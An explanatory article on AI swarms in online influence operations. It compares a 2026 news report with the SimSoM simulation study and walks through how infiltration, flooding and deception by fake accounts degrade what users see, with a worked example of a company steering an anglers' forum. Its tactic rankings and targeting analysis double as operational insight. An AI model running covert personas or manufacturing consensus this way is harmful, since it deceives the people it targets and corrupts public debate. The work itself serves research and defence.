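# The infiltration simulation and the evidence on AI swarms in online communities

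## What was reported in February 2026

An influence operation is an organised, covert attempt to change what a public believes or does. Governments and political parties have run them on social media for years, largely through accounts that pose as independent people. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have raised the question of whether software could do most of this work. An operator could then run thousands of fake personas, each with its own history and manner, to talk to real users and steer them towards a single goal. Researchers call such a group an AI swarm. Their evidence on swarms comes from computer simulations, experiments on volunteers, investigations of real platforms and tests of detection methods. It is easy to draw conclusions from one kind of evidence that only another could support.

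On 12 February 2026, The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, published *Swarms of AI bots can sway people's beliefs* by Filippo Menczer, a professor of informatics and computer science at Indiana University. The article described a study from "last year" in which Menczer and his colleagues simulated swarms of fake accounts using different tactics on a target community. "One tactic was by far the most effective: infiltration", Menczer (2026) wrote, meaning that the fake accounts get real users to follow them. He added that once inside, a swarm can create the illusion of broad agreement, and that people tend to believe what everyone around them seems to be saying.

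Many people will have seen the article only as a link. The summary that The Conversation attached to it described a simulation of bots "powered by today's AI" that can "influence what people believe". Other outlets, including the South African technology site Stuff, reprinted the text within days. The study Menczer described did not put AI-driven accounts into a simulated network and watch users' opinions shift, though a reader who took the summary literally would conclude that it did.

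### The terms, on an anglers' forum

A hypothetical forum for anglers in one river valley has two thousand members. Each member sees a feed of recent posts from the other members they follow. A company wants to build a dam upstream and doesn't want the anglers to object.

The company pays someone to open an account as a retired postman who has fished the river for forty years. This is an inauthentic account, which poses as an independent person while somebody with a hidden aim controls it, by hand or by software. If a program does some or all of the posting, the account is also a social bot. Social bots are not new, and the crude ones post the same sentence under fifty names. A moderator who sorts the posts by wording will find them in an afternoon.

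With a language model, the fifty names can praise the dam in fifty different ways and answer questions about it. An AI agent is a language model that someone has set up to pursue a goal over many steps, with a memory and the ability to act. This lets the postman learn in March that one member ties his own flies, chat about it for weeks, and bring up the dam in May.

An AI swarm consists of many such agents. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) define it by five features. The agents keep lasting identities and memories, work towards shared objectives while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and the platform respond, need little human oversight, and can operate across several platforms. On the forum, that might mean three hundred invented anglers, some who favour the dam from the start and others who complain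 about it at first and slowly change their minds. They would drop arguments that fail to persuade and also post in the valley's Facebook group, while one company employee checks on them once a week.

A hub is an account with far more followers than most. In this forum, it might be the woman who posts the water levels every morning. If she reposts something the postman wrote, nearly everyone sees it.

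A newcomer with no view about dams also reads the twenty relaxed posts and concludes that the people who know the river are not worried. Psychologists call this social proof, the tendency to believe or do something because many others seem to. If the company controls all twenty accounts, the newcomer has met a synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement produced by coordinated inauthentic accounts. UBC's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) quotes Daniel Thilo Schroeder, who calls it "the illusion that everyone agrees, engineered at scale". Each post may be harmless or even true, but together they mislead the newcomer about how many people hold the view.

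Researchers can hardly test this on real anglers, because the experiment would do to them what it was meant to warn about. Platforms also release little data. One substitute is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many simple actors follow rules and the researcher observes what happens to the group. In such a model, "agent" means any simulated actor. It need not contain any AI and may follow a single instruction, such as "pick one message from your feed and repost it". A headline about "simulated agents" can therefore refer to AI systems or to actors that only follow simple rules.

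### Who did what

The February report draws on three documents, and only the oldest contains a simulation. *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, published in PNAS Nexus on 29 June 2024, introduced SimSoM, an agent-based model of a generic social media platform. Bao Tran Truong, Xiaodan Lou, Alessandro Flammini and Menczer, who all worked at Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media, compared several tactics for spreading low-quality content. Infiltration did the most harm, cutting the average quality of what real users saw by more than half.

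The finding is older than its 2024 date suggests. In *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas*, Lou, Flammini and Menczer (2019) ran an earlier version of the model and reached much the same ranking, with infiltration of a critical fraction of the network doing more damage than attention-grabbing posts or the targeting of influential users. The core result therefore came about three years before the November 2022 release of ChatGPT, the technology that the 2026 summary linked to it.

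The second document is the article by Schroeder, Cha and colleagues whose definition of a swarm appears above. Science published it on 22 January 2026 as a Policy Forum, a format for arguments about policy. Its 22 authors include computer scientists, psychologists, the journalist Maria Ressa and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador. Schroeder, the first author, works at the research institute SINTEF in Oslo. The article warns about swarms and proposes defences, but it reports no new experiment or simulation. It recommends simulations for testing detection software. In August 2026, *IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) presented a framework for simulating AI-run campaigns. This framework is separate from SimSoM, and it cannot be the study in Menczer's article because it came out half a year later.

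Menczer is the only person on both author lists. The Science article cites the SimSoM paper once, to support the statement that AI agents can infiltrate vulnerable communities with tailored appeals and win followers. The paper gives limited support for this because it did not test whether fake accounts can win followers. Truong and colleagues set the probability that a real user follows a fake account, then simulated the effect on feeds.

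According to the affiliations in the preprint by Schroeder and colleagues, two of the 22 authors work in Germany, Meeyoung Cha at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum and David Garcia at the University of Konstanz. Both institutions publicised the article. The University of Konstanz, in *The next generation of disinformation* (2026), presented it on 23 January as the work of an international team. The Max Planck Society, in *AI "swarms" could quietly threaten democracy*, quoted Cha on the misinformation she had studied during the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither press release reports a simulation by the team. The German news site heise online used the words "simulated majorities" in the headline of *AI swarm attacks* to mean faked agreement among users. The simulation that Menczer described is the work of the Indiana group.

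The third document, Menczer's own article of 12 February, contains no new data. He recounts how his group found a network of more than a thousand AI-assisted bots on Twitter in 2023, mentions the team that had "sounded the alarm" about malicious swarms, and then turns to the simulation. Someone reading quickly could mistake the team's warning and the simulation for one piece of research.

Menczer also dates the simulation to "last year", which in an article of February 2026 means 2025. The paper that fits his description appeared in June 2024, and its preprint was last revised on 12 June of that year. This is almost certainly the paper he meant. In *How foreign operations are manipulating social media to influence your views*, published on the same website on 8 October 2024, Menczer (2024) described the same kind of comparison with the same result, and he named the model, SimSoM. The Science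 team posted its preprint in 2025, but that paper is the warning and contains no simulation. Menczer most likely got the year wrong, though an unpublished rerun of the model in 2025 would also fit his words. Either way, the result looks newer and closer to current AI than the published study is.

### What the report added to the study

Nothing in SimSoM corresponds to the summary's phrase "powered by today's AI". Its inauthentic accounts follow fixed rules and use no language model. Each message is represented by two numbers, one for quality and one for appeal, and contains no text. The accounts cannot hold a conversation, remember a user or change course when something fails. Truong and colleagues say that such accounts may be run by human trolls, software or both. Their model does not distinguish between these cases, so its result applies equally to paid human commenters and to an AI swarm.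 Of the five parts of the definition in Science, SimSoM's accounts clearly meet only the shared objective.

Menczer described the same study differently over time. His 2024 article referred to malicious agents who control inauthentic accounts, and it introduced generative AI after the results, as something that makes believable accounts cheaper to create and manage. By 2026 he was describing the simulation itself as one of "swarms". The argument linking the two descriptions is reasonable. If infiltration is the most damaging tactic and language models make it cheap, then they make the most damaging tactic cheap. Menczer gives the example of agents that chat about a recent match with a sports fan and about the day's headlines with someone who follows the news. But SimSoM cannot confirm that language models make infiltration cheap, because that is a claim about what AI can do with real people.

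There is a larger gap between the title of the 2026 article, which describes bots that "can sway people's beliefs", and SimSoM, whose simulated users have no beliefs. The researchers measured the average quality of the messages in users' feeds, relative to a network without fake accounts. Applied to the anglers, a model of this kind could estimate how far the company's posts would crowd out better ones, but not whether anyone would change their mind about the dam. The researchers write that they examine only the capacity "to suppress information quality rather than to drive consensus to a particular ...". They mention models in which a small committed minority wins a whole population over to its view, but those are other people's work and have a different aim.

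The February article relies on social proof to link what people see in their feeds to what they believe, and that link needs evidence from psychology. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the 2016 Russian Twitter campaign that detected no effect on opinions or turnout, though they attribute this partly to the limits of human operators. In 2024, Menczer was more cautious, writing that it was unclear whether online influence campaigns can sway elections.

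The headline claim therefore needs support from several other sources, and it would fail if any one of them proved unsound. None of this is a criticism of the simulation as research.

### Five questions

The invented postman is useless to the company until real anglers follow him. SimSoM assumes that some real users follow fake accounts, so it can't show whether such accounts can win followers. That evidence has to come from accounts that tried to win over real people, or at least from simulations in which the accounts must earn their followers.

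SimSoM was built to study whether that spreads their content, and the Indiana result bears directly on this question. A few hundred followers might spread the postman's posts across the whole forum, or the posts might drop out of view within the hour.

Only experiments on people can show how often apparent agreement changes minds, and how long any change lasts. An angler who reads twenty posts in favour of the dam may stay opposed, or may begin to doubt without saying so.

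In September 2026, The Jerusalem Post relayed a New York Times investigation into groups in China, Iran and Israel that had used open-source AI to run thousands of autonomous bots on social media. A month later, Walulya (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, still found no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms conduct influence operations at scale. The two statements may be compatible, depending on what counts as "fully" autonomous and "at scale".

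A moderator who sorts posts by wording cannot catch three hundred AI-run accounts that all write differently. Menczer concedes that his laboratory's bot detector could not tell the AI-assisted accounts of 2023 from human ones. He hopes to detect swarms through patterns that appear only across many accounts, such as when they post, how they move through the network, and how their stories shift together.

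## How the simulation works

SimSoM is a simple program in which accounts follow one another. Whenever an account becomes active, it either posts a new message or passes on one from its feed. Once the feeds have stabilized, the researchers calculate the average quality of the messages in them.

### The real users

The list of who follows whom comes from Twitter. Truong and colleagues started with an existing dataset drawn from a 10% random sample of public tweets from June 2017. It covers accounts that shared at least ten links to news sites, including at least one to a site that fact-checkers had labelled low-quality, and excludes accounts that looked automated. Most accounts have a partisanship score, which is the average political bias of the news sites they linked to, from −1 (left-leaning) to +1 (right-leaning). A misinformation score is the fraction of an account's posts that linked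 to unreliable sites.

To make the simulation faster, the researchers kept only accounts with both scores and then cut the network down to its most tightly connected part. They used k-core decomposition, which repeatedly removes accounts with too few links to the others, until every remaining account had at least 94. This left 10,006 accounts. Because this core was much denser than the original network, the researchers deleted links at random until the average account had as many as in the original data, which left 1,809,798 links. The average account follows about 180 others and has about 180 followers, though the hubs have far more. Accounts with many followers also tend to follow many others. The network has two well-separated political camps, left and right.

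These users are not typical of Twitter. They exclude people who read a lot but seldom post, and since the sample caught only one tweet in ten, most of them had probably shared far more than ten news links that month. Truong and colleagues wanted a community that was both active and vulnerable to misinformation, because manipulators seek out such communities. That choice makes sense for studying a target community, but not for making estimates about a whole platform.

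The researchers also made three scrambled copies of the network to test whether its shape matters. One keeps the hubs but not the political camps, another keeps the camps but not the hubs, and the last is fully random.

### The inauthentic accounts

The researchers add about 500 inauthentic accounts to this network, equal to 5% of the number of real users. The percentage is based on a rough estimate of how common bots were on Twitter, which is very hard to determine.

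The program builds the inauthentic network one account at a time, starting from four that all follow each other. Each new account follows three existing ones. It picks the first at random. For each of the other two, it has an equal chance of following someone the first account follows or another account chosen at random. This gives the inauthentic network some hubs and many closed triangles, as in real social networks. The inauthentic accounts never follow real users or reshare their messages, so content passes only from the inauthentic network to the real one.

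For each of the roughly five million pairs of one real user and one inauthentic account, SimSoM makes the real user follow the inauthentic account with probability γ, the infiltration parameter. At the default value of 0.01, a real user follows about five inauthentic accounts alongside 180 real ones, and each inauthentic account has about 100 real followers. At 0.1, the highest value in the main experiments, a real user follows about fifty inauthentic accounts, more than a fifth of all the accounts the user follows. At the lowest value, 0.0001, only about one real user in twenty follows any inauthentic account.

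Truong and colleagues point out that adding inauthentic accounts has the same effect on quality as raising γ, so they vary only γ. They fix all the links before the first message is sent, so nobody unfollows or blocks anyone during a run. They justify this with evidence that people are slow to unfollow.

Some runs replace random followers with targeted ones. A user's chance of following an inauthentic account rises in proportion to a chosen trait, such as the user's follower count, misinformation score or partisanship, but each inauthentic account still has the same number of real followers on average. These runs imitate an operator who goes after influential or susceptible people.

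### One step, and one feed

When an account becomes active, it either posts a new message or reshares one from its feed, each with probability 0.5. This even split matches the average ratio of new posts to reshares among English-language tweets. The message then goes into the feeds of all the account's followers.

A feed holds the 15 most recent distinct messages from the accounts a user follows. The average user follows about 180 accounts, so the feed has no room for even one message from each, and a message that nobody reshares soon drops out. Users see a stranger's message only if someone they follow has reshared it, whereas many current platforms also recommend posts from accounts a user doesn't follow.

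Which message an active user reshares depends on chance, weighted by this rule:

P(m) = a·e·r / Σ a·e·r

P(m) is the probability of choosing message m. The program multiplies the message's appeal a, its engagement e and its recency r, then divides by the sum of the same products for every message in the feed. Appeal is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Engagement counts how many times the accounts that the user follows have shared the message. Recency depends on t, the time since the message first entered the user's feed:

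r(t) = exp(−0.4·t^0.4)

A message that has just arrived has a recency of 1. Its recency falls quickly at first and then more slowly, to 0.67 at age 1, 0.37 at age 10 and 0.08 at age 100. The researchers took this curve from data on how readers' attention to online news fades.

Suppose one of the anglers from the river valley has only three messages in her feed. The first is a new post about water levels. The second is a weak joke that four of her friends have shared. The third is an older pro-dam post by the invented postman, written to be as appealing as possible.

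| Message | Appeal a | Engagement e | Age t | Recency r | a·e·r | Chance of a reshare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water levels | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.200 | 24% |
| Joke | 0.1 | 4 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.268 | 32% |
| Dam (inauthentic) | 1.0 | 1 | 10 | 0.37 | 0.366 | 44% |

The joke has half the appeal of the post on water levels but is more likely to be reshared, because four friends have passed it on. The postman's message is the oldest and only one account has shared it, but its appeal outweighs both disadvantages. These chances apply only if the angler reshares something. Half the time she posts her own message instead, so her overall chance of resharing the dam post at this step is about 22%.

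If she does, it enters the feeds of all her followers as a share from a real person, even if they have never followed the postman. They may reshare it in turn, and for any user who follows several of them, its engagement rises with each share. An inauthentic account with a hundred followers can therefore reach people well beyond that hundred.

### Quality and appeal

The resharing rule does not depend on a message's quality. Truong and colleagues describe real users as intending to share good information, but a simulated user is just as likely to reshare a worthless message as an excellent one if the two have the same appeal, engagement and recency. The program assigns each message a quality value and uses it only to calculate the average.

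Most messages from real users in SimSoM have high quality but low appeal. For each new message, the program draws quality q and appeal a separately, both between 0 and 1. Quality follows the distribution P(q) = C·exp(10q), where C is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Average quality is about 0.9, and fewer than one message in a hundred falls below 0.5. Appeal follows P(a) = 5(1 − a)^4. Average appeal is one sixth, and only about 3% of messages score above 0.5.

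The evidence for the quality curve comes from 110,224 Twitter posts from 9 to 29 March 2020, described in the supplement to the December 2023 version of Truong and colleagues' preprint. Each post carried a coronavirus hashtag and linked to a news site rated by NewsGuard, a company that scores the reliability of news outlets. Truong and colleagues used the outlet's score as the quality of the post, so a misleading comment on an article from a highly rated newspaper would count as high quality. The number of retweets was only weakly related to this score, with a rank correlation of −0.13, so they treat quality and appeal as independent.

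They had no direct data on appeal, so they chose a distribution that gives a realistic spread of reshares in the simulation, with a few messages going viral and most getting few or no reshares. This is a reasonable way to set a quantity that can't be observed, though other distributions might fit the same pattern about as well.

In SimSoM, messages created by inauthentic accounts always have a quality of 0. This assumes that the operator wants to spread bad content, such as disinformation, conspiracy theories or links to malicious software. SimSoM leaves out a synthetic consensus built from true posts, because it cannot represent a harmful message of high quality.

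### Deception and flooding

The deception parameter φ controls the appeal of inauthentic messages. With probability φ, such a message gets an appeal of 1, which is the highest possible and six times the average for a real user's message. Otherwise the program draws its appeal from the same distribution as for real users. If the postman's dam post had average appeal, its chance in the feed above would drop from 44% to about 12%.

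Flooding, θ, is harder to define because Truong and colleagues describe it in the published article variously as a boost to engagement, a multiple of the volume of posts, and extra exposure. The most concrete description, in their methods, is that an inauthentic account shares the same message θ times so that the message seems to have more engagement than it has earned. In the anglers' feed, θ = 4 would raise the dam post's engagement from 1 to 4 and its chance of a reshare to about 76%. At θ = 64, the highest value the researchers tried, the chance would be 98%.

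A feed lists each message only once, so the extra shares, as described, make one message look popular without filling more of the 15 places. An operator who posted 64 different messages an hour could instead push other people's posts out of the feed directly. The published rule describes the first tactic, although the word "flooding" suggests the second.

By default, φ is 0 (no deception), θ is 1 (no flooding), and γ is 0.01. The researchers start from these settings and vary one tactic or combine several.

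### How the researchers measure the damage

The feeds of the 10,006 real users have room for about 150,000 messages at a time. The program averages the quality of all the messages in these feeds and excludes the feeds of inauthentic accounts.

This average fluctuates from step to step, so the program smooths it. Each smoothed value is 80% of the previous one plus 20% of the latest average. When two successive smoothed values differ by less than 0.01%, the program treats the system as settled and ends the run. The researchers do ten runs for each combination of settings, each from a different random start, and average the results. They then divide this result by the quality of the same network without inauthentic accounts to get the relative quality, where 1 means no damage.

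Relative quality is roughly the share of feed space taken up by real users' messages. Quality affects neither a message's appeal nor its chance of being reshared, so real users' messages in the feeds should average about 0.9 however active the inauthentic accounts are. The overall average can fall only when inauthentic messages, each with a quality of 0, take up space in the feeds. If relative quality drops to 0.5, inauthentic accounts wrote about half of what real users see, including messages that friends reshared. SimSoM essentially models how far messages spread, so its results would be the same if a quality of 0 meant "advertises a dam", regardless of accuracy.

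### Which parts come from data

*If It Looks Like a User* (2026), a paper by the developers of a newer simulator, calls SimSoM "minimalistic" and criticises existing simulators for typically relying on stylised parameter choices. It adds that researchers have rarely checked such models against the outcomes of real interventions.

The first objection is only partly fair to SimSoM. The follower network, the balance of new posts and reshares, the fading of attention, the quality of real users' messages and the length of the feed are all based on measurements. The feed length comes from about ten million scrolling sessions on Tumblr's mobile app during two weeks of 2016. The data recorded how many times a user scrolled at least 500 pixels and then paused for a second or more. But SimSoM combines Twitter's follower network from 2017 with Tumblr scrolling habits from 2016 and news links from the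 early pandemic, and these conditions never existed together on any one site.

Truong and colleagues report that their results hold for other feed lengths and posting rates. The supporting runs in the December 2023 supplement cover feeds of 1 to 128 messages and posting probabilities from 0.1 to 0.9, all on the network without inauthentic accounts. Because these runs test only the baseline, they can't show that the tactics would keep the same order of harmfulness if people had longer feeds.

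The three tactic parameters have no measured values. The researchers varied them over wide ranges to see what would happen, which is normal for this kind of model.

### Where the model came from

Truong and colleagues built SimSoM on a model that Weng, Flammini, Vespignani and Menczer published in 2012, in *Competition among memes in a world with limited attention*. Simulated users in that earlier model could attend to only a few messages at a time, so messages competed for their attention. This limit alone made some messages go viral regardless of their quality. Later researchers treated the model as a critical branching process, in which each share leads on average to exactly one more, and derived the same pattern of a few huge successes among many failures.

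In 2017, Menczer and colleagues published a study in *Nature Human Behaviour* that was later retracted. In its model, users preferred good information but had limited attention and too much to read. According to BuzzFeed News' *A Viral Study About Fake News Was Just Retracted*, the study found that low-quality information was as likely to go viral in the model as high-quality information. News outlets covered the study widely as an explanation of fake news.

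The team retracted the paper on 7 January 2019. PBS added an editor's note to its own story about the research, Akpan's *Study retracted* (2017), reporting that the team had cited a software bug and a discrepancy in the modelling. Menczer told BuzzFeed News that the team had found the error itself and had contacted the journal at once. One finding still held: the more overloaded users are, the more likely they are to share low-quality information, even when something better is in their feed. But limited attention alone was no longer enough to support the larger claim about virality.

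Six months later, on 13 July 2019, the first version of the SimSoM paper appeared as a preprint titled *Information Pollution by Social Bots*. Its model kept users' limited attention and added bots designed to pollute the network. The retracted study had tested whether bad information could win among well-meaning users with too much to read, without an adversary, and the added bots made it possible to measure how much damage an adversary could do to those users.

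The researchers revised this preprint several times and retitled it twice, first as *Manipulating the Online Marketplace of Ideas* and then with the title of the 2024 article. They also changed the model's rules. The early model ran on an artificial network, with bots at 10%, and three quarters of all actions were new posts. Real users' messages had no appeal separate from their quality, so others shared good content more readily, an advantage it lacks in the final version. All the versions share one preprint entry, so it is easy to mix them up and describe SimSoM's rules incorrectly.

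The retraction does not directly count against SimSoM's results, because they do not depend on the withdrawn claim. Infiltration was the most harmful tactic under both the early rules and the final ones. An error in the code could still have gone unnoticed, as one did in 2017, but Truong and colleagues have published their code and data, so other researchers can check for errors.

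## What the simulation found and what it can show

When every real user has a 10% chance of following each inauthentic account, the average quality of what real users see falls to less than half its normal level. Neither of the other tactics does as much damage on its own. The table gives the relative quality, where 100% means no damage, that Truong and colleagues report for the most extreme settings they tried.

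| Tactics at full strength | γ | θ | φ | Relative quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infiltration | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | below 50% |
| Flooding | 0.01 | 64 | 0 | below 70% |
| Deception | 0.01 | 1 | 1 | about 70% |
| Flooding and deception | 0.01 | 64 | 1 | below 70% |
| Infiltration and flooding | 0.1 | 64 | 0 | 40% |
| Infiltration and deception | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 40% |
| All three | 0.1 | 64 | 1 | 30% |

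When infiltration, flooding and deception are all at full strength, relative quality falls to 30%, meaning that inauthentic accounts wrote about 70% of what real users see. Menczer based his 2024 statement that manipulation could reduce quality by 70% on this combination. When infiltration is low, flooding and deception together reduce quality only slightly more than either does alone.

The December 2023 preprint reports the same percentages as the published article, but with flooding at 32 instead of 64, and the figure of 32 still circulates. In the preprint, Truong and colleagues defined the flooding parameter θ as the ratio of exposure to inauthentic content to exposure to authentic content, whereas the published methods describe an account that shares one message θ times. Perhaps doubling the flooding hardly matters at that level, or perhaps the two versions measure it on different scales.

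### How much infiltration is 10%?

If the follow probability γ is 0.1 for each of 500 accounts, a user is almost certain to follow at least one of them. The last column below gives this chance, calculated as 1 − (1 − γ)^500.

| γ | Real followers per inauthentic account | Inauthentic accounts per user | Share of the accounts a user follows | Users following at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.03% | 5% |
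| 0.001 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.3% | 39% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 5 | 2.7% | 99.3% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 50 | 22% | practically all |

In the headline result, where γ = 0.1, a typical user follows fifty of the 500 inauthentic accounts. Each account attracts only a tenth of the community, but they attract different users, so together they reach everybody. Even at the default of 0.01, fewer than one user in a hundred follows none of them. Truong and colleagues write in their discussion that inauthentic accounts can do severe damage even if they attract "only a small fraction of the community". That phrase fits each account's following, but their combined following is hard to call small.

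In the early version of the model, Lou and colleagues saw quality drop abruptly once γ passed about 1%, and they concluded that bots need to induce "as little as 1% of the humans in the network to follow them". That threshold depends on the model's sparse network and is no guide to a real platform. The standard network had 10,000 humans and 1,000 bots, and each human followed just three other humans. At γ = 0.1%, the average human also followed about one bot, so bots made up a quarter of the accounts behind the feed. At 1%, the average human followed about ten bots, which made up ten of the thirteen accounts. The drop therefore lies in the range where bots come to outnumber a user's real friends, and the charts use a logarithmic scale for γ, which makes such a change look sudden. In the 2024 network, which has 500 inauthentic accounts and where people follow about 180 others, the average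 person would not follow as many inauthentic accounts as real friends until γ reached 36%.

### Why a fifth of the accounts fill half the feed

At γ = 0.1, inauthentic accounts are about 22% of a typical user's sources, yet they supply more than half of the average feed. Resharing explains part of the difference. Suppose that all accounts are equally active and that real users reshare at random. The inauthentic share x of a feed then satisfies

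x = 0.22 + 0.78 × 0.5 × x

Here 0.22 is the share that comes directly from inauthentic accounts. The other term is the share that real friends pass on, because half of their actions are reshares and a fraction x of those carry inauthentic messages. Solving for x gives about 36%, which is well above 22% but less than half.

Some of the remainder probably comes from engagement, which favours messages that several inauthentic accounts have shared among themselves. Some must also come from differences in how many people each user follows. SimSoM gives every real user the same chance of following a given inauthentic account. At γ = 0.1, a person who follows only 40 real users also follows about 50 inauthentic accounts, more than half of all the accounts they follow. For a person who follows 1,000 real users, about 50 inauthentic accounts make up less than 5%.

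This also helps to explain why hubs lower relative quality. When Truong and colleagues compared the Twitter network with its scrambled copies, relative quality was significantly lower in the networks with hubs, with or without the two political camps, which made no significant difference themselves. In the Twitter data, accounts with many followers also follow many others, with a rank correlation of 0.9. Good messages therefore pile up in the feeds of the hubs, where they compete with each other and soon go out of date, while the inauthentic messages reach everyone evenly.

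The result depends on the assumption that a person who follows forty accounts is as likely to accept a particular fake as a person who follows a thousand. People who follow few accounts may well be choosier, in which case hubs make a community less vulnerable than the simulation suggests. The very small p-values do not support this assumption, since they only rule out chance differences between runs of the same program.

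### Influential and partisan targets

In SimSoM, an operator who concentrates on influential users does less damage overall than one who picks up followers at random. The same holds for an operator who concentrates on habitual sharers of misinformation, or on users who lean towards one political side. The result for influential users is unexpected, because the woman who posts the water levels in the anglers' forum looks like a better target than a member with six followers.

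This is because each inauthentic account keeps the same average number of real followers in every run, so each follower it gains among the hubs is one it loses elsewhere. Once inauthentic messages have filled most of the 15 places in a hub's feed, further ones mainly compete with each other, and users whom the operator ignored keep fairly clean feeds. With a political target, the messages circulate inside one tightly connected camp and go stale before they reach the other camp.

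These runs all used high infiltration (γ = 0.1), because Truong and colleagues saw no significant differences at lower levels. In the early version, Lou and colleagues found that targeting hubs was slightly more harmful than random following when infiltration was low, especially if users reshared a lot and posted little of their own. An operator with few followers might therefore still benefit from targeting influential users such as the water-level woman. The advice to ignore such users suits an operator who already has a huge following.

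Truong and colleagues also state that targeting backfires only if the operator wants to spread content across the full community. The average covers everyone, but the targeted users do end up with worse feeds. Targeting could therefore still serve a company that needs to win over the forum's committee, or a campaign interested in the voters of one district, even when SimSoM scores the result as a failure.

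### How far single messages travel

The researchers also reconstructed reshare cascades, because average quality doesn't show how individual messages spread. A cascade is the tree that grows when followers reshare a message, their followers reshare it again, and so on. Higher appeal made the cascades of inauthentic messages larger, but higher infiltration enlarged them most. This comparison was also unequal, because the researchers varied flooding and deception while holding infiltration (γ) at 0.001, where most users follow no inauthentic account.

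In the preprint, Truong and colleagues said that this result appeared to conflict with the idea that false news spreads widely because it is novel and exciting. In the published article, they instead present the effect of appeal as consistent with that idea, though they still suggest in the discussion that novelty may not be the main explanation. The milder reading is better because appeal does increase spread in the model, and how its effect compares with that of infiltration depends on the value chosen for γ.

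More useful, perhaps, are the figures on exposure. Outside researchers can often count reshares on a real platform but can rarely see who viewed a message. In a simulation they can count both. Truong and colleagues treated a user as exposed if the message was in the feed when the user became active. Exposures outnumbered reshares by roughly ten to one. They also grew more slowly than reshares, following the relation

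exposures ∝ reshares^ν

with ν about 0.80 for inauthentic messages and 0.56 for those of real users. If reshares rise tenfold, exposures rise about 6.3-fold for an inauthentic message and 3.6-fold for a real one. The fit covers cascades of 10 to 1,000 reshares. Within that range, each additional reshare brings an inauthentic message more new viewers than it would bring a real user's message.

### Is infiltration "the most effective" tactic?

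The ranking depends on how far the researchers pushed each tactic. They raised γ a thousandfold, from 0.0001 to 0.1, θ from 1 to 64, and φ across its whole range, from 0 to 1. They held γ at 0.01 when they varied flooding and deception, and at that value inauthentic accounts are under 3% of a typical user's sources. If they had stopped raising γ at 0.01, infiltration would have come last, because the curves for flooding and deception both start from that point and go down.

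The three scales also don't share a unit, so infiltration at γ = 0.1 can't be equated with flooding at θ = 64. One could compare them by the resources each requires, but SimSoM doesn't model these. Raising γ from 0.01 to 0.1 means persuading real people to click "follow" about 450,000 more times, while raising θ from 1 to 64 means changing a number in a script. But an account that shares everything 64 times is easy to spot, and SimSoM has no moderators to suspend it. With a fixed budget and some risk of discovery, either infiltration or flooding could rank higher. Truong and colleagues call for more work on attackers with limited resources, though in connection with targeting.

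In the model, adding accounts has the same effect on quality as raising γ, because what matters is the total number of links from real users to fake ones. An operator with 5,000 inauthentic accounts and 100 followers each should therefore do about the same damage as one with 500 accounts and 1,000 followers each. The result is as much about the number of accounts as about infiltrating the community, and the number may be the greater worry when software can create accounts cheaply.

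It is still reasonable to make the weaker claim that, over the ranges the researchers explored, the size of the inauthentic accounts' following mattered more than how often or how deceptively they posted. When γ is zero, these accounts are isolated and harmless, whatever they post and however often. Flooding and deception only multiply the effect of the following they already have.

In his 2024 article, Menczer described infiltration as fake accounts that "create believable interactions" with people and so get them to follow. SimSoM takes that following as an input, so it cannot show that AI accounts would reach a γ of 0.1, or even 0.01. Investigators could estimate γ from real operations. If they found that the fake accounts in a community of 10,000 had 100 genuine followers each on average, γ would be about 0.01, and they could use the simulation's curve to estimate the expected damage.

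### Committed minorities

In Menczer's 2026 article, the swarm creates an illusion of agreement, and people come to share the opinion. SimSoM cannot show this change because its simulated users have no opinions. The closest measure in either version is the diversity of messages, which Lou and colleagues calculated in 2019 from how evenly the feeds were divided among different messages. Diversity fell sharply as infiltration rose. Fewer distinct messages in circulation might make a community look more united.

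Another family of models deals with opinions directly and centers on "zealots", a minority who push one view and never change their minds. Lou and colleagues compare inauthentic accounts to zealots. The comparison fits because a fake account that poses as an angler to support a dam can't be persuaded to oppose it.

The voter model is the simplest case. In each round, every ordinary member copies the opinion of a randomly chosen member, zealots included. Let z be the zealots' share of the community and o the share of members who oppose the dam. In the next round, the opponents are the ordinary members who happened to copy an opponent, so

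next o = (1 − z) × o

If one member in twenty is a zealot, opposition shrinks by 5% a round, halves in about 14 rounds and never recovers. A smaller group of zealots needs longer but eventually wins, because they are the only members who never give way.

That conclusion holds only if no real members are firmly committed to the other side. If some real anglers will oppose the dam whatever anyone says, the ordinary members split, on average, in proportion to the sizes of the two committed groups. With 100 invented supporters and 50 immovable opponents, two thirds of the ordinary members end up in favour and one third against. Most communities that care about something contain a few immovable people, so a swarm is less likely to win over everyone than the version without committed opponents implies.

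In other models, followers are harder to convert. Lou and colleagues summarise work in which the time needed to convert the whole population drops sharply once the committed share passes a critical value. They also cite a finding that zealots need fewer members to succeed when they push their message more actively. This matters for AI swarms because software can keep posting at any hour.

These models include a way for a stubborn minority to change the majority's opinion, which SimSoM lacks. But they assume that persuasion happens, much as SimSoM assumes that inauthentic accounts have followers. An angler in a voter model copies a stranger's opinion because the rule requires it, and only experiments on people can show how often anyone does so. One also cannot feed SimSoM's output directly into a zealot model, because SimSoM measures the share of a feed that inauthentic accounts fill, while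 a zealot model depends on the share of people whom a reader takes to hold a view. A neighbour who posts three hundred times is still only one person. Truong and colleagues leave to future research whether inauthentic accounts, placed strategically within or across political camps, could sway users by distorting how popular an opinion appears.

### The authors' caveats and their defence

The first limitation that Truong and colleagues list in the preprint is the assumption that all real users are similar. As a counterexample, they cite American conservatives, who are more likely to share low-credibility content. The published version shifts the emphasis to the complex thinking involved in real sharing, which SimSoM replaces with one rule based on chance. Users in the model differ in whom they follow but not in how gullible they are. In a population that varied in gullibility, the average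 damage might be similar, but it would surely fall less evenly.

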